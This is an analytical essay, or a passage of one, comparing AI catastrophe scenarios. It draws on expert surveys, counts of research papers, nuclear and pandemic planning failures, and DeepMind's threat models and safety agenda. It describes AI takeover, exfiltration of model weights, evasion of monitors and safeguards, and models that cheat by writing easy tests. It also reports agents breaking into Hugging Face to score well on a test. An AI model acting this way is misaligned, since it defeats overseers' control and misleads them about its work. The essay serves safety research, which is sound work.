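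The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios, most of which had no public write-up. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence. Clarke and his co-authors concluded that the alternatives needed more research, because the superintelligence scenario had received "far more scrutiny" than others that looked about as likely.

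Respondents disagreed a lot, despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person put the probability at 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had chosen at random. The mean answers were 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other", not far from the 17% each that someone with no information might give to six options. So the survey doesn't establish that the scenarios are about equally likely, only that respondents as a group could not say which was more likely.

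Survey respondents also considered a misaligned optimiser more likely than the paperclip story. Three of the five scenarios involve AI systems with goals that people did not want, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50%. Only the scenario in which one machine suddenly rises to power had fallen to around 10%. Clarke and colleagues point out that even this fall has more than one explanation. Respondents may have come to think that something else would happen first, without finding the scenario any less plausible in itself.

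The arguments had changed as well. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals with the assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump. The argument relied heavily on the jump, which explained how one system could outrun every rival and why people would have no chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Later writers, among them Christiano and Grace, kept the problem of goals but dropped the jump. Others dropped both and worried about misuse, war, or competition that wears away human values. Clarke and colleagues refer readers to Ben Garfinkel, Richard Ngo and Tom Adamczewski for this history. They add that most of the newer arguments existed only in blog posts, which were less thorough than a book and had not been peer reviewed.

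The estimates are hard to compare because the superintelligence scenario had lost support after years of criticism, whereas most of the rival scenarios had been prominent for only about four years when the survey went out. Some of those might also have lost support after as many years of criticism. Clarke and his co-authors drew the modest conclusion that researchers should examine the newer scenarios, and the evidence supports that better than it would support moving defences from one danger to another.

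Newer evidence is patchy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still reports a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. In the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, specialists most often described an existential disaster as a takeover by unaligned AI. Some objected to the assumptions behind that scenario, and others emphasised instability, extreme inequality and the gradual loss of human power. The misaligned optimiser therefore still seems to be specialists' default scenario, though interviews like these don't show how likely they think it is.

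*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found different priorities among a wider panel. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can see how the group responded. The 272 participants ranked dozens of AI risks, and those near the top included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, the centralisation of power, and false information. People could cause most of these dangers with AI that follows instructions.

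### Counting the papers

Several teams have counted publications to try to measure what researchers work on, which can differ from what they believe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic databases for work up to November 2023, added papers they found through influential works, and kept 383. They sorted these into eight groups by the type of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes when its data contains wrong labels. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", covered machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

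By this count, scenarios like the paperclip maximiser get the least attention. But the result depends heavily on the search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. They acknowledge that they left out most work that had not been peer reviewed, as well as online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the debate about misaligned optimisers takes place. Their count is good evidence against the idea that safety research as a whole is about extinction, but it has little bearing on the 2020 complaint that one extinction scenario had received more scrutiny than the others.

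*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses finer categories, and some of them roughly match the rival scenarios.

| Risk that the papers address | Count |
|---|---|
| Instrumental goals | 120 |
| Accumulative systemic risks | 114 |
| Cyberattacks | 40 |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups | 20 |

Instrumental goals, which are central to the paperclip argument, come up six times as often as coups and destabilisation. Accumulative risks come up nearly as often as instrumental goals, so slow catastrophes are not obviously neglected. The clearest mismatch is between the low count for coups and the Delphi panel's ranking, which put the centralisation of power near the top. The two categories are not identical, since power can also become centralised in companies without a coup, but coups are a good candidate for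 a neglected danger. As the previous section found, they are also the danger for which other safeguards are most likely to backfire.

A larger count suggests that the published literature neglects every kind of catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 72% were on interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

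The count of 28 papers probably understates the interest in misaligned AI. A researcher who studies the inner workings of a model may be looking for hidden goals, or may only want to know why the model misreads certain sentences, and either paper would be classified as interpretability. Classifying papers by method hides this difference in motive, but the difference doesn't matter if the finished method works for both purposes.

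*Whose Safety?* contains stronger evidence of an imbalance in where researchers look for danger. Nearly all of the papers measured models, while about 1% studied people, 0.8% used evidence from systems in use, and 0.4% audited a system. Measuring models suits a danger that originates inside a machine, as the paperclip maximiser's does, but it is much less suited to a coup or gradual disempowerment, which depend on what officials, companies and voters do with machines.

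The paperclip story may not have caused this. Machine-learning and language-processing conferences and journals published 97% of the safety papers, and researchers in those fields know how to test models. Experiments are also much easier to repeat on a language model than on a government. These researchers would probably have studied models even without the paperclip story.

Most of the growth in AI safety research has been in topics other than takeover. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the number of safety papers at leading AI conferences rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. The most common topic was "information hazards", which includes problems such as models leaking private data. The imbalance that Clarke and his co-authors described therefore seems to persist in how specialists discuss existential catastrophe, but not in the published research as a whole, which includes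 relatively little work on coups, weapons or anything that requires studying people.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Critics in public debate make a broader complaint, that stories about human extinction, whichever scenario they use, draw attention away from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* collects examples from 2023. An editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday, and critics in the *Washington Post* accused people worried about extinction of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

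In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that governments can pass only so many laws in a year and that academics cannot consider every risk at once. They concluded that making it a global priority to prevent extinction by AI would take effort away from dealing with surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end civilisation but receives little money because it is so improbable. They did not want research on existential risk to stop, and thought some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative AI, would be useful straight away.

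Kasirzadeh, who distinguished decisive from accumulative catastrophe, argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that focusing on a single extreme scenario also sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's unreliable systems. It can lead the public to believe that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and lawmakers may dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. Supporters of extinction stories reply that they focus attention and attract money. Kasirzadeh accepts that focus has value, but says it becomes counterproductive if it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

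Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the result. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

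The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was too uncertain to be much evidence of an effect. If attention were a fixed quantity, ratings for present harms should have fallen. In the third experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

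One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, with 3,000 participants, those who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, and if all of them were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by luck. After correction for the number of tests, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. They then repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants and found a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Their figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the later result is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the first.

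These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or job losses, at least straight afterwards. They can't show what years of such headlines would do. Participants can also rate every danger as serious, whereas a minister with one slot for a bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as humanlike, similarly treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

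The evidence about institutions is mostly examples. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that the subject is already influencing policy. They mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023. They also discuss SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies liable for harm if California's governor had not vetoed it.

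Such examples show that talk of extinction has reached politicians. To show that it crowds out attention to present harms, critics would need to identify a measure against those harms that failed because lawmakers were busy with extinction, and neither example includes one. Moreover, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect outside assessments and liability for developers to reduce misuse as well as takeover.

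Richards and colleagues give a better example of how priorities could conflict. Rules against publishing AI models make sense if the fear is a rogue system that nobody can recall. But the same rules could make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. This negative spillover would occur even if lawmakers had unlimited time.

Extinction stories may also be too weak to crowd out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for better regulation, say in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and don't see how such stories relate to their own lives. Drawing on a test of messages with 1,063 people, they report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

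AI researchers don't seem to be preoccupied with extinction either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of those surveyed named an existential threat as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. If extinction stories have distorted anyone's priorities, the effect is most likely to appear in the budgets of particular funders and the agendas of particular governments, which none of these studies measured.

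### A small leak at Three Mile Island

Other fields have more experience of planning around one bad scenario, and sometimes a different accident happened. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor was severely damaged.

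The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported later that year. It traced part of the trouble to regulators and companies asking, reasonably, what the worst possible equipment failure would be. One answer was the sudden break of a huge pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water. Engineers studied large breaks thoroughly and designed plants to withstand them. A "preoccupation" with large breaks then developed, along with the attitude that if people could control them, they did not need to worry about lesser accidents.

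A lesser accident can differ from a large one in more than severity. After a large break, the equipment has to respond automatically because people have no time to do anything useful. A small leak develops slowly, and its outcome can depend on what the operators do. Designers who think only about large breaks have little reason to consider what an operator needs to know.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island, with nothing to distinguish the important ones. The control room displayed the reactor's temperature and pressure but did not directly indicate that, together, these readings meant the water was turning into steam. The Commission said these defects were "perhaps" due to the concentration on large breaks.

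Its caution is right, because the operators were also poorly trained and their written procedures were confusing. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor system, had described a similar incident in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He strongly urged the company to send out clear instructions, but none were sent. Since the industry ignored a real event, a second planning scenario might not have helped.

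Planning for the large-break scenario had also produced equipment that was almost entirely adequate for a smaller accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the equipment good enough that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The preparation failed because the people in charge did not understand the smaller accident well enough to leave the equipment alone.

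The closest parallel in AI is the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect. Controls built for a scheming AI may well contain a confused one too, but people have to keep them running on ordinary days, when warnings are ambiguous and switching the controls off would save time. The Commission thought combinations of small failures deserved thorough study partly because they happen much more often than huge failures.

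### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

From 2005 until just before Covid, British government risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. Officials put its likelihood at 3% a year because there had been three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

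The planners did have a second scenario for infectious disease. It covered a new disease other than influenza, but they based it on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, which spread much less easily than Covid. The two scenarios assumed very different numbers of deaths in Britain:

| Risk assessment | Pandemic influenza | Another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
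| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Concentrating on influenza was sensible given these figures. A 3% yearly chance of 750,000 deaths averages 22,500 deaths a year, while the SARS-like outbreak would cause only 200 a year even if it happened every year. The planners' mistake was to leave out of the table a new coronavirus that could spread worldwide. To use invented figures, a 1% yearly chance of 500,000 deaths would have averaged 5,000 a year, 25 times the most that the SARS-like scenario could contribute in 2014 or 2019.

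Covid fell between the two scenarios. The SARS-like one assumed that officials would stop the outbreak by tracing contacts. The influenza one assumed that about half the population would fall ill, and left out countermeasures. Contact tracing therefore appeared only in the scenario for a small outbreak, but in 2020 Britain needed it on a national scale and had no system it could expand. Even for the small outbreak there may have been no national plan. The risk assessments referred to one for SARS, but the government never produced it for the Inquiry, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and she says ministers and officials virtually abandoned it on their first encounter with Covid.

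The influenza scenario assumed more deaths than Covid went on to cause in Britain, although lockdowns and vaccines held the real number down. Planning for a severe case was not enough, because a plan for coping with many deaths doesn't automatically help prevent a smaller number.

Planning around a single scenario does not fully explain this failure. Hallett separately criticises planners for treating illness and death as inevitable instead of asking how to prevent them. This flaw would have hurt Britain in an influenza pandemic too. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with this criticism. He accepted that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but said they also needed a practical plan for when everything else had failed.

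Hallett agrees with experts across the Western world that influenza "was – and remains – the greatest risk", and she does not say that the planners should have ignored it. But SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that coronaviruses could be dangerous, so she thinks a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable. She also repeats a warning from an official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic that people might mistake a reasonable worst-case scenario for a prediction. People have made much the same mistake with the paperclip maximiser, which began as a lesson about possible minds.

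Katharine Hammond, who had run the government office responsible for the assessments, gave the Inquiry the best defence of planning around a few cases. She said it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen, and that preparing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. Her office aimed to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. That strategy is reasonable if the chosen scenarios require the right capabilities, but these scenarios did not require large-scale contact tracing.

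### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both inquiries began after a disaster and worked backwards to the scenario that planners had missed. Nobody holds an inquiry into a neglected danger that never materialised, or into a large pipe break that a well-designed plant survived. These two failures therefore show how planning around one case can go wrong, but not how often it does.

The neglected dangers in these cases also had precedents, which planners could have found in their own records. SARS had killed people, and operators at another plant had already made the mistake that wrecked Three Mile Island. An existential catastrophe from AI has no precedent, and a coup with an obedient robot army is as hypothetical as a paperclip maximiser. But the lesson about ignored warnings applies directly to smaller AI incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

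The misaligned optimiser also differs from a leaking valve or a virus in that it would look for ways round a safeguard, which favours it as a planning case. Influenza was the worst case only in the number of deaths, whereas the misaligned optimiser is also the most difficult opponent. Preparing for the optimiser may therefore cover more of the other cases than preparing for influenza did, but it won't cover those in which the opponent is a person who controls the safeguards.

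After Three Mile Island the nuclear industry could redesign its control rooms, and Britain has since added more general pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment. Nobody could make such corrections after human extinction, which also gives planners a reason to spend more on scenarios that allow no second attempt, even if others are more likely.

The Covid Inquiry agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the government's methods in 2021, that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the Inquiry that very unlikely events with huge impacts will still have those impacts if they occur. Defenders of the paperclip maximiser could make the same argument. The Inquiry's findings therefore count against relying on the paperclip maximiser alone, but also against dropping it for being improbable.

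Britain's planning was also far more centralised than AI safety research is. A single office wrote the risk assessments, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely copied its method, so one omission affected the whole country. No office assigns scenarios to AI researchers. Many of them can still follow a fashionable idea, but anyone who thinks it is wrong can work on something else, and the paper counts suggest that most do.

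Hammond's problem of limited staff does apply to AI safety, which has too few people to prepare for every scenario in the literature. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a wider range of scenarios "representative of the different risks", which is a much smaller set than all the scenarios anyone can imagine. A new scenario is worth adding if it requires a response that the existing ones don't. Britain needed to plan for a disease that called for mass contact tracing, not for a second strain of influenza. Another scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over would add little, because the defences would be mostly the same. A coup by the people who run the AI would add a good deal, because some of the safeguards against an AI takeover could help them carry it out.

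## How a choice of scenarios becomes a research programme

If a scenario is worth adding only when it calls for new work, it should make clear what that work would be, and many scenarios don't. The paperclip maximiser has inspired plenty of research, but it is hard to say whether the results would apply to any machine that people will build.

### Two halves of the same story

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers whose threat models DeepMind later reviewed, proposed a way to check for this problem in an online talk on 14 February 2021. According to the announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, researchers with a good threat model can judge a project by how much it reduces the chance of the scenario that model describes.

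In his slides for the talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah argues that the two halves of a threat model, the development model and the risk model, must describe the same AI.

| Threat model | How people build the AI | How it goes wrong | Research this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser | Unknown | Its plans go better with power, survival and resources | Make it stop maximising, or give it the right goal |
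| Neural networks | Training by trial and error, or on language | Unknown | Nothing in particular |
| Bad generalisation | Training neural networks on diverse tasks until they develop general skills | The world changes, and the AI adapts but no longer does what people want | Better training objectives, interpretability, a search for bad cases, safe fallbacks |

The utility maximiser is a general version of the paperclip machine, with no particular goal specified. Its danger is so clear that remedies are easy to think of. Mild optimisation would have Bostrom's machine, which is told to make 32 paperclips, stop once it was reasonably sure it had made them. Impact regularisation penalises a plan for how much else in the world it changes. Engineers could also have the machine learn its goal from how people behave. But when Shah asks how likely AGI is to be a utility maximiser, he answers with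 a shrug emoticon, because the threat model doesn't include any account of how someone would build one.

An impact penalty is an extra term in a formula for choosing actions, so an engineer can add one to a program that contains such a formula. A language model consists of billions of numbers and has no such formula to edit. The engineer can give high-impact behaviour low scores in training, but must then find out whether the model has learned to avoid side effects in general or only the ones that graders notice, which is a different research problem and one that the paperclip story doesn't include.

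MIRI would answer that any machine able to finish long projects will behave like a maximiser, however people build it. If so, the risk model could apply without a development model, but researchers still wouldn't know what to change in the machine.

Neural networks had the opposite gap in 2021. Shah thought AGI could plausibly come from language models or from deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. But knowing that a machine learned by filling in missing words doesn't explain how it would cause a disaster, so researchers had no specific problem to fix.

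Bad generalisation is a scenario that suggests several lines of research. Shah's example of a change in the world is a pandemic, which might affect, say, an AI that schedules a country's freight and has learned in normal years that full lorries mean well-stocked shops. In the pandemic, it skilfully reroutes everything to keep the lorries full, mostly with goods nobody needs. Interpretability research might reveal whether the network had learned to value stocked shops or full lorries. Adversarial training would search beforehand for situations in which the lorries are full but the shops are poorly stocked. More varied training data could include such situations from the start, and a detector for unfamiliar conditions could hand control to a simpler, safer system.

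Bad generalisation would cause an existential catastrophe only if the AI also had enormous influence or resisted correction. Otherwise, lorries full of the wrong goods are a temporary setback. Instrumental convergence would explain how the AI came to meet either condition, so the case for catastrophe from bad generalisation may have to rely on the same argument as the paperclip maximiser. Shah said in 2021 that nobody yet had compelling examples of a development model and a risk model for the same AI, and he presumably included his own.

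His test also measures usefulness more than truth. DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* judged threat models by how well they help researchers think of and choose between alignment projects, and warned readers not to take its criticisms as overall verdicts. A threat model could do badly on that test and still describe what will happen.

### What the training method reveals

Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 4 December 2025, he used a development model to limit a risk model. He agrees that developers could easily train an AI to deceive them by accident. But he expects reinforcement learning to use tasks that last a week, or a month at most, so the natural prediction is an AI that cheats to get a high score by the end of the week. Taking over the world is a poor way to do that, and an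 AI would need much longer-term goals to have a reason to try. Shah accepts that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, which is partly why he works on the problem, but he doesn't think people should expect it by default.

This argument depends on an assumption about the length of training tasks, which researchers can measure. It also covers only takeover, and AI agents can cause harm without seeking that. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently for little more than a good score on a test.

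A development model can also suggest remedies. Shah described a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, which deals with cheating that takes more than one step. Suppose an AI has to write tests for a program and then write the program. It could write very easy tests and then a bad program that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforces what the AI did earlier, so it learns to write easy tests.

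MONA scores each step separately. An overseer judges the tests by how useful they look for the rest of the job, and the final result doesn't affect the score. Suppose, for illustration, that proper tests lead to an average final reward of 3 and easy tests to 10. Ordinary training favours the easy tests. Under MONA, the overseer might give the proper tests 8 and the easy ones 5. Even an overseer who couldn't tell them apart and gave both 8 would create no incentive to cheat.

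MONA's disadvantage is that an overseer may also give a low score to a brilliant step that he doesn't understand. Shah says this is to some extent unavoidable, because a creative insight and a creative cheat can look the same from outside. If the AI explains its plan to the overseer, that should recover some of the lost performance. Bostrom's story wouldn't lead anyone to MONA, because MONA works by removing a link in the training process and Bostrom's machine had no such process.

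Monitoring an AI's written reasoning depends even more on how developers build the AI. Most language models are transformers, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers and can return to an earlier layer only through the words the model writes. A hard problem takes more steps than the layers allow, so the model must write down some of its reasoning. It writes in readable language because it first learned from human text. Shah's median guess was that this kind of monitoring would stay useful for about four or five years. A different design could make it ineffective sooner, and researchers need a development model to know which designs to worry about.

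### How much detail a story needs

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in the spring of 2021, someone asked Christiano why people had written so few concrete threat models. He guessed at several reasons. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people prefer vaguer stories that might be true. It isn't clear what anyone should do with a detailed story, and most researchers have another project they find more promising. Writing one is hard and slow, and a reader with the right background will still spot a mistake, which is demoralising, especially if others then use the mistake to dismiss the whole view. He added that many of the people most interested in predicting the future expected AI to improve extremely fast, which left them with less to describe.

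The arithmetic supports his first reason. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a 0.8⁶, or about 26%, chance of happening. A version with only three of those steps has a 51% chance. A claim as general as "AI may one day do something people don't want" is practically certain to be true, but it gives a researcher no idea what to work on.

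For someone planning defences, however, extra steps are an advantage. If the catastrophe needs all six steps, a safeguard that halves the chance of any one of them, from 80% to 40%, also halves the chance of the whole scenario, from about 26% to 13%. The benefit is smaller if the AI can get round the safeguard. If it does so in half of the cases the safeguard would have stopped, the chance falls only to about 20%.

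Shah's team plans partly in this way. To take over, an AI inside a company would probably have to plan without being monitored, and perhaps copy its weights to computers outside the company's control. The team therefore wants AI agents to have identities separate from those of the employees they work for, and to justify each permission they request. Monitors would read the agents' reasoning and pass anything suspicious to people. These measures would also hinder an AI that was after something else, even though a takeover may never happen in the way the team imagines. If an agent lied in a request, for example, its written justification could help prove the lie.

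The post *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* also recommends that people working on alignment have in mind a scenario they are trying to prevent. But it warns that forecasts which break one failure into a chain of claims, as Carlsmith's does, can miss other dangers. Its own scenarios include terrorists who get scientific help from a model, and a model that imitates a dangerous person too well. Fixing one may not fix the other. For example, developers could train a model never to threaten its users and still leave it willing to help a user plan an attack.

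The post ranks its scenarios by how embarrassing it would be if people failed to prevent them. Embarrassing failures deserve serious attention when one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, even if most developers know better. If each of 20 developers independently has a 95% chance of avoiding an obvious mistake, the chance that all of them avoid it is only 36%. A list that excluded scenarios because they seemed too stupid to happen would therefore miss some real dangers.

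Security engineers often describe threats at a level of detail between a full story and a vague worry. They specify what an attacker can do but leave open who he is. They might assume that he knows of one or two unpublished flaws and has an accomplice in the company who isn't an administrator. An AI version could assume a model that recognises most tests and can write code nobody reviews, but can't change the system that monitors it. This leaves out the model's motives and the order of events, yet engineers can still build the situation and test whether their safeguards hold. The approach covers only dangers that involve an attacker, so it would be little use for studying gradual disempowerment.

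Even a sensible scenario can go out of date. Shah recalled that, two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of training models on alignment research so that the models could help with it. Opinion has since moved towards filtering such text out, because it might teach a model to play a malicious AI and could tell a misaligned model which safeguards to expect. People drew opposite conclusions about the same data depending on whether they pictured an AI research assistant or an opponent. Shah gives this shift as a reason why companies shouldn't make firm promises about particular safety methods.

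### Dividing ten units of effort

After researchers choose their scenarios, they still have to decide how much work each one gets. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI takeover accounts for 50% of the total risk, a coup 30% and a war 20%. Suppose also that there are ten units of effort to divide, and that e units devoted to one danger leave a fraction exp(−e/4) of its risk. Every four units then cut that danger's remaining risk to 37% of its previous level.

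Putting all ten units into preventing a takeover reduces that risk from 50% to about 4% of the total. The risks of a coup and a war are unchanged, so 54% of the total remains. The best plan puts each bit of effort where it removes the most risk. It starts by spending about two units on takeover, which lowers that risk to 30%, level with the coup. It then splits about 3.2 units between takeover and coup, which lowers both to 20%, level with the war, and divides the rest equally among all three. In total, takeover gets about 5.2 units, the coup 3.2 and the war 1.6, and 41% of the risk remains.

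That calculation assumes that work on takeover does nothing about the other dangers. Now let each unit spent on takeover also count as s units against the coup and s units against the war. With T, C and W for the effort on each danger, the share of risk left is

0.5 exp(−T/4) + 0.3 exp(−(C + sT)/4) + 0.2 exp(−(W + sT)/4)

| Spillover s | Risk left if all effort goes to takeover | Risk left with 5.2, 3.2 and 1.6 |
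|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 68% | 44% |
| 0 | 54% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 28% |

The two plans tie at a spillover of about one fifth. At one half, concentrating on takeover beats every other division, even though half of the original risk came from elsewhere. Between these extremes, a mixture does best. For example, at one fifth, a division of 7.6, 2.0 and 0.4 leaves 32%, slightly less than either plan in the table.

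Nobody has measured s for real safety work, and it surely differs between pairs of dangers. Judging by the comparison of safeguards, it is probably high between different kinds of AI takeover but low or even negative between a takeover and a coup, so a single average could hide a serious problem.

The shares of 50%, 30% and 20% are just as doubtful, since specialists disagreed widely about such figures in the 2020 survey. One response is to look for a plan that does tolerably well whatever the true shares are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such method, robust decision making, which climate and disaster planners use to test their options against many possible futures. In the example, an even split of the ten units leaves 43% of the risk whichever danger it comes from. That is only slightly worse than the 41% left by the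 best plan if the estimates are right, and much better if they are badly wrong. If all the risk came from war, that plan would leave about two thirds of it, and putting everything into takeover would leave all of it. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such methods remain largely untested for advanced AI.

Another assumption of the model is that work progresses equally fast on all three dangers. If work on takeover progresses only a fifth as fast and there is no spillover, the best plan gives takeover 2.0 units, the coup 4.8 and the war 3.2, so the most likely danger gets the least work. Someone who believed the problem was that hard might want more people in the field or a ban on building the machine, but neither option is in the model.

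Researchers aren't interchangeable either. A specialist in neural networks may contribute very little to work on constitutional law. The model allocates no resources to dangers that nobody has listed, and it sets the whole allocation at once, whereas real researchers learn as they go and can change direction.

### Three agendas

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan rests on unusually explicit assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues assume that companies will keep using today's methods, in which learning and search use growing amounts of data and computing power. They see no reason for AI to stop at the human level, think it plausible that very powerful systems will arrive by 2030, and accept that AI could speed up its own development. They also assume that AI's abilities won't make large jumps without large jumps in computing power and research effort.

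Much of the research follows from these assumptions. Since powerful AI might come soon, the plan favours safeguards that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods. Since AI might surpass its supervisors, the plan uses AI to help with the supervision. For instance, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. If progress stalled, much of this work would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If a completely different method replaced today's, Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

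The plan uses a deliberately general risk model that sorts dangers by who, if anyone, means to do harm: the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment, and nobody in mistakes and structural risks. It addresses misuse and misalignment, where developers face an adversary they can resist by technical means. It leaves mistakes to ordinary testing, and structural risks to institutions that a developer can't create alone.

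This way of sorting separates some familiar scenarios that could all end with machines in charge. If people deliberately let an AI escape control, the plan treats that much like misuse. If the AI escapes against their wishes, the plan counts it as misalignment. If people gradually hand over their decisions to AI, the risk is structural, so the plan excludes it.

The plan also postpones some misalignment dangers. One is goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it learns new concepts while it works. Shah and colleagues thought models in early 2025 were too poor at that kind of learning for this to be urgent, and advised researchers to keep measuring it. Another is superintelligence, which they expect to have abilities nobody has thought of yet. They hope earlier, aligned AIs will help align it. Monitoring and access controls can't replace that help, because they might stop a misaligned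 model from doing severe damage but wouldn't make it try its best to align its successor.

Shah defended this short horizon in the interview with 80,000 Hours. His team usually plans for between three months and five years ahead, and he thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have foreseen every problem with superintelligence. If the team were unprepared for a problem that was coming soon, it might have to slow development or talk to governments. One objection is that some problems could take longer to solve than the time left once the team sees them coming, especially if AI research accelerates. Shah replies that AI that speeds up capabilities work should speed up technical safety work about as much, because the two are so similar. He is less confident that it would speed up governance, which takes different skills and which governments may not want to hand to AI. There may therefore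 be least time to deal with the dangers that the plan leaves to institutions.

Revising threat models as new abilities appear has another drawback. Between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, Shah's team improved its account of how models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and changed its tests to match. Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that the safety standard was shifting as the models became more capable. Shah says the team had learned more about where the danger lay, but admits that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from changing the tests so that a new model passes. He suggests having independent auditors examine the tests in detail.

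*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* starts from a wider range of harms. Its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. It followed a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes. It divides research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures that are not prevented. Resilience became a separate heading in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions were increasing despite efforts to prevent them.

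The Consensus also translates this research into seven policy areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- child safety and abusive images
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- models that anyone can download
- loss of control

The misaligned optimiser is one of many cases of loss of control. The contributors say that such scenarios can involve one AI or many, can be accidental or intentional, and can include a gradual transfer of influence. To study the danger, they break it into abilities that researchers can test, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. Success in one of these tests is evidence about that ability only, and does not show that current systems could escape control altogether.

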